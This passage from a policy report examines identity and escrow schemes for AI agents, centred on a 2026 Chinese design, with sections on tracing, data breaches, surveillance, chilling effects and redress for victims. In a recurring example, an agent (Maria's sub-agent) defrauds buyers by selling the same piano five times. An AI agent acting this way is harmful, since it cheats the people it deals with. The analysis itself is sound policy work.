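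He and colleagues make the same objection, since in practice the state would probably choose the members. They also think managing and replacing keys across national institutions would be costly. But they concede that a threshold scheme resists abuse better than the one they helped to build.

### China's national identity layer

A July 2026 paper by He and colleagues describes an escrow system that splits information between two Chinese state bodies. The Ministry of Public Security, which is the police ministry, runs the online service that holds the person's identity. The State Information Center, an institution under the country's economic planning agency, has records of which agents belong to that person but not the person's name. The system is voluntary under current law.

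The authors are insiders. Yifan He is the chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and part-owns the joint venture that operates it. His co-authors work at the State Information Center, the internet registry CNNIC and the state's data service for organisations. They disclose all this and acknowledge that outsiders can't reproduce the system. Their claims about its strengths therefore need more caution than the weaknesses they admit.

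A person links an agent to themselves in five steps:

1. The user opens the Center's app, which sends them to the police ministry's identity service.
2. The service verifies the user, including by a face scan. It gives the Center a confirmation and a reference number, but no name. The Center always gets the same number for this person, and any other organisation would get a different one.
3. The Center issues the user a decentralised identifier.
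4. The user installs a connector program from the Center wherever the agent runs, such as on a laptop. The agent creates a key pair and registers the public key with the Center.
5. The Center signs a credential that links the key to the user's identifier, and CNNIC gives the agent an address that resembles an email address.

The user scans their face only once. When the agent later calls a service that requires accountability, it generates a new proof from its credential. The service checks and stores the proof.

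| Party | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Police ministry's identity service | The name and the reference number | The agent |
| State Information Center | The reference number, the user's identifier and the agent's key and address | The name |
| CNNIC | The agent's address and public key | The name and the reference number |
| Services | The agent's identifier and what it did there | The name and the reference number |

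If the agent defrauds somebody, an investigating authority reverses the process:

1. It uses the proof that the service kept to identify the agent.
2. It orders the Center to hand over the reference number for that agent.
3. It orders the police ministry's service to turn the number into a name.

Only the investigating authority holds both halves of the information. Companies are easier to trace because the system checks them against the state's register of organisations, which is largely public.

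### What the builders concede

The split protects against an intruder or a dishonest employee at either body, but both bodies belong to the same state. He and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both to cooperate, and that only legal duties, not technical controls, guard against an improper request. Their list of authorities that may trace an agent includes law enforcement. Police who obtained the reference number from the Center would presumably take it to an identity service run by their own ministry, so the second barrier looks weaker than the first in criminal cases.

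The system doesn't notify people who are traced. He et al. say that this matches most countries' practice, but some countries do require notice. American law requires a judge to ensure that the people named in a wiretap order are notified within 90 days after the tap ends, although the judge can postpone the notice. A similar rule for agents would have to apply to the investigating authority, because only the authority knows why it wanted the name.

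Each body can log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the logs to check whether a whole trace was proper, because whoever did so would hold both halves. He and colleagues withdraw any claim that every trace is auditable and propose an oversight body with the power to compare the logs. Later in the paper, they still credit the escrow model with making compulsion auditable, which is hard to reconcile with that admission.

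The reference number protects the person, but the agent shows the same public identifier to every service. If Amir's agent used this system, his 30 services could still match all 435 pairs of records. They wouldn't get his name from the identity layer, but they might get it from the agent's bookings and orders. The Center can also see that several agents belong to one person, and it can block all of that person's credentials at once if authorised agencies request it. The paper by He and colleagues leaves open which agencies may ask for this and how the person could appeal.

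Sub-agents that use the same connector share their parent's key, so the system would have led investigators to Maria but not to the sub-agent that sold her piano five times.

### Whether it launched

The builders planned to launch publicly in the third quarter of 2026 and then publish a second version of the paper with operating data. They promised to publish a count or range of traces where the rules on government data allow it, and not to treat a low number as proof of success. Neither a launch announcement nor the second version seems to have appeared by early December.

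Related schemes have moved ahead. In October, CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud launched a platform that gives agents identities based on domain names, certificates and a tamper-resistant public log, according to the technology site IT168. Its design is different, and IT168's report doesn't mention the police ministry's service. On 4 November, organisers of a forum in Wuzhen released a platform for registering and looking up agent identities, but the account in Science and Technology Daily doesn't name the platform's operator. On 28 November, Sina carried an official notice of national rules on the mutual recognition of distributed digital identities, which probably include the identifiers in He and colleagues' system. These developments show official interest in agent identity, but not that He and colleagues' system is running.

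### Breaches and new uses

Chan, Kolt and colleagues warned that a breach could expose agents' IDs to the public and that a legal investigation could expose them to a government. Anyone who obtains a user's identity can also pass it on, even if the original rules prohibited it.

Such leaks are common enough to plan for. In 2022 someone offered to sell what they said were records on a billion people from a Shanghai police database, and journalists confirmed details by phoning some of the people in a sample. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. Registered names and records of agents' activity could leak in the same ways. A thief with both might not need the reference number to match them, because people often mention their own names and addresses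 in chats.

Governments also find new uses for data they already hold. Singapore introduced its TraceTogether app in 2020 to trace contacts of people with Covid-19 and assured the public that it would use the data for nothing else. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The police had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then passed a law limiting police use of the data to investigations of seven categories of serious crime.

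The Singapore case suggests that a promise to limit how data will be used is weak unless a law backs it before collection begins. He and colleagues expect similar pressure to extend tracing from serious crime to minor infractions and civil disputes. They recommend independent oversight, an expiry date on tracing powers and published statistics. Deleting records early would be more reliable than these safeguards, because nobody can leak or repurpose a log that no longer exists, but it would also give victims less time to complain.

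### Whether people would hold back

People may avoid asking about sensitive subjects if they think somebody is keeping a record. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20% after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches in 11 countries before and after the revelations and found fewer searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government. The news was also changing during the periods both studies compare, so fear of surveillance may not explain all of either drop.

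South Korea is a closer parallel because it required identification. From 2007, large websites had to verify the real names of people who posted comments. The communications regulator found that the share of abusive comments fell by less than one percentage point in the following year. Google switched off uploads and comments on its Korean YouTube site in 2009 instead of complying. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in 2012, finding that it restricted speech without a clear public benefit.

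The Korean results may not apply to agents, because commenting is public and most of an agent's work is private. Nobody seems to have measured whether people ask their agents fewer sensitive questions when the agents carry identifiers. Any such effect probably depends on whether users believe the service their agent contacts can identify them. Pairwise pseudonyms could therefore reduce the effect as well as prevent matches, provided that people understand and trust them.

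### Agent IDs as a tool of control

Some critics see agent identification as the beginning of mass surveillance. They argue that an issuer would have to inspect a personal assistant's memory and instructions to certify it as safe, and so would learn about its user's illnesses, travel and relationships. They also doubt that governments would leave this data to an independent body. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. These critics would require IDs only for the agents of companies and governments, and would let the authorities obtain a private person's data only with a court order.

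The objection is persuasive against certificates of safety, but much less so against an identifier that only links an agent to its principal. In the Chinese design, the Center needs a public key and a reference number, and the services keep the records of the agent's actions. Exempting personal agents would also have exempted Maria's assistant, which cheated five people.

However, identity schemes tend to collect more than the link. Hadfield and colleagues propose keeping a profile of each agent that could include its "intent", a description of what it is trying to achieve. If an agent's task is to find a divorce lawyer or an abortion clinic, that field would reveal what the pseudonym was supposed to hide. They would let the profile's contents vary by context and put private data in escrow, but a service with bargaining power could still require the field for access.

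He and colleagues acknowledge that a critic could say their system makes the agent economy visible to the state and protects privacy only from businesses. They reply that registration is voluntary, that businesses never receive names from the system, and that neither state body can identify anyone on its own. But registration will become less voluntary if banks and platforms start to refuse unregistered agents, as they would have to for the register to reach people who mean harm.

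The paper therefore recommends escrow only in countries where companies threaten people's privacy more than the state does and where courts really restrain the authority that traces agents. Where courts don't, its advice is "do not deploy escrow here." It doesn't judge whether China passes this test, saying that this needs a legal analysis outside its authors' expertise. It also argues that countries with strong courts should refuse tracing requests from countries without them unless the requests meet the receiving country's standards, and predicts that the agent economy will split between these two groups of countries.

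### Victims of anonymous agents

Hadfield et al. start from the opposite problem, that people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse. He et al. add that a system in which nobody can ever trace an agent provides immunity instead of accountability. On this view, there must be some way to trace an agent to a person, and the debate should be about who controls it.

Privacy advocates can argue that victims often need their money back more than they need a name. A buyer who paid by card can usually ask the bank to reverse the payment, and a marketplace could require a deposit from each selling agent, all without the buyer learning who runs the agent. But a £500 deposit wouldn't cover refunds to five buyers who each paid £400 for the same piano, and money doesn't compensate for a threat or a leaked medical record. The same person could also send out another agent.

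Escrow doesn't guarantee redress either. Services in the Chinese system never learn the owner's name, so a defrauded buyer can't get it from them and must persuade the authorities to start a trace. He and colleagues defend this by arguing that letting victims identify an agent's owner would also help prying service operators and apps that pool their records. But the police may have little interest in one missing piano, which would leave the buyer hardly better off than with an anonymous agent.

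Victims could also seek the name of an agent's owner through a civil court. Since 1973, English courts have been able to order someone who became mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to disclose who the wrongdoer is. If victims could seek a similar order against a registry, a judge could weigh their evidence against the owner's privacy, and the police would not need to be involved. Lawyers' fees could easily exceed a loss as large as the price of a piano, so the procedure would need to be cheap, perhaps a standard form in a small-claims court. The registry could also notify the owner and let them object before it releases the name.
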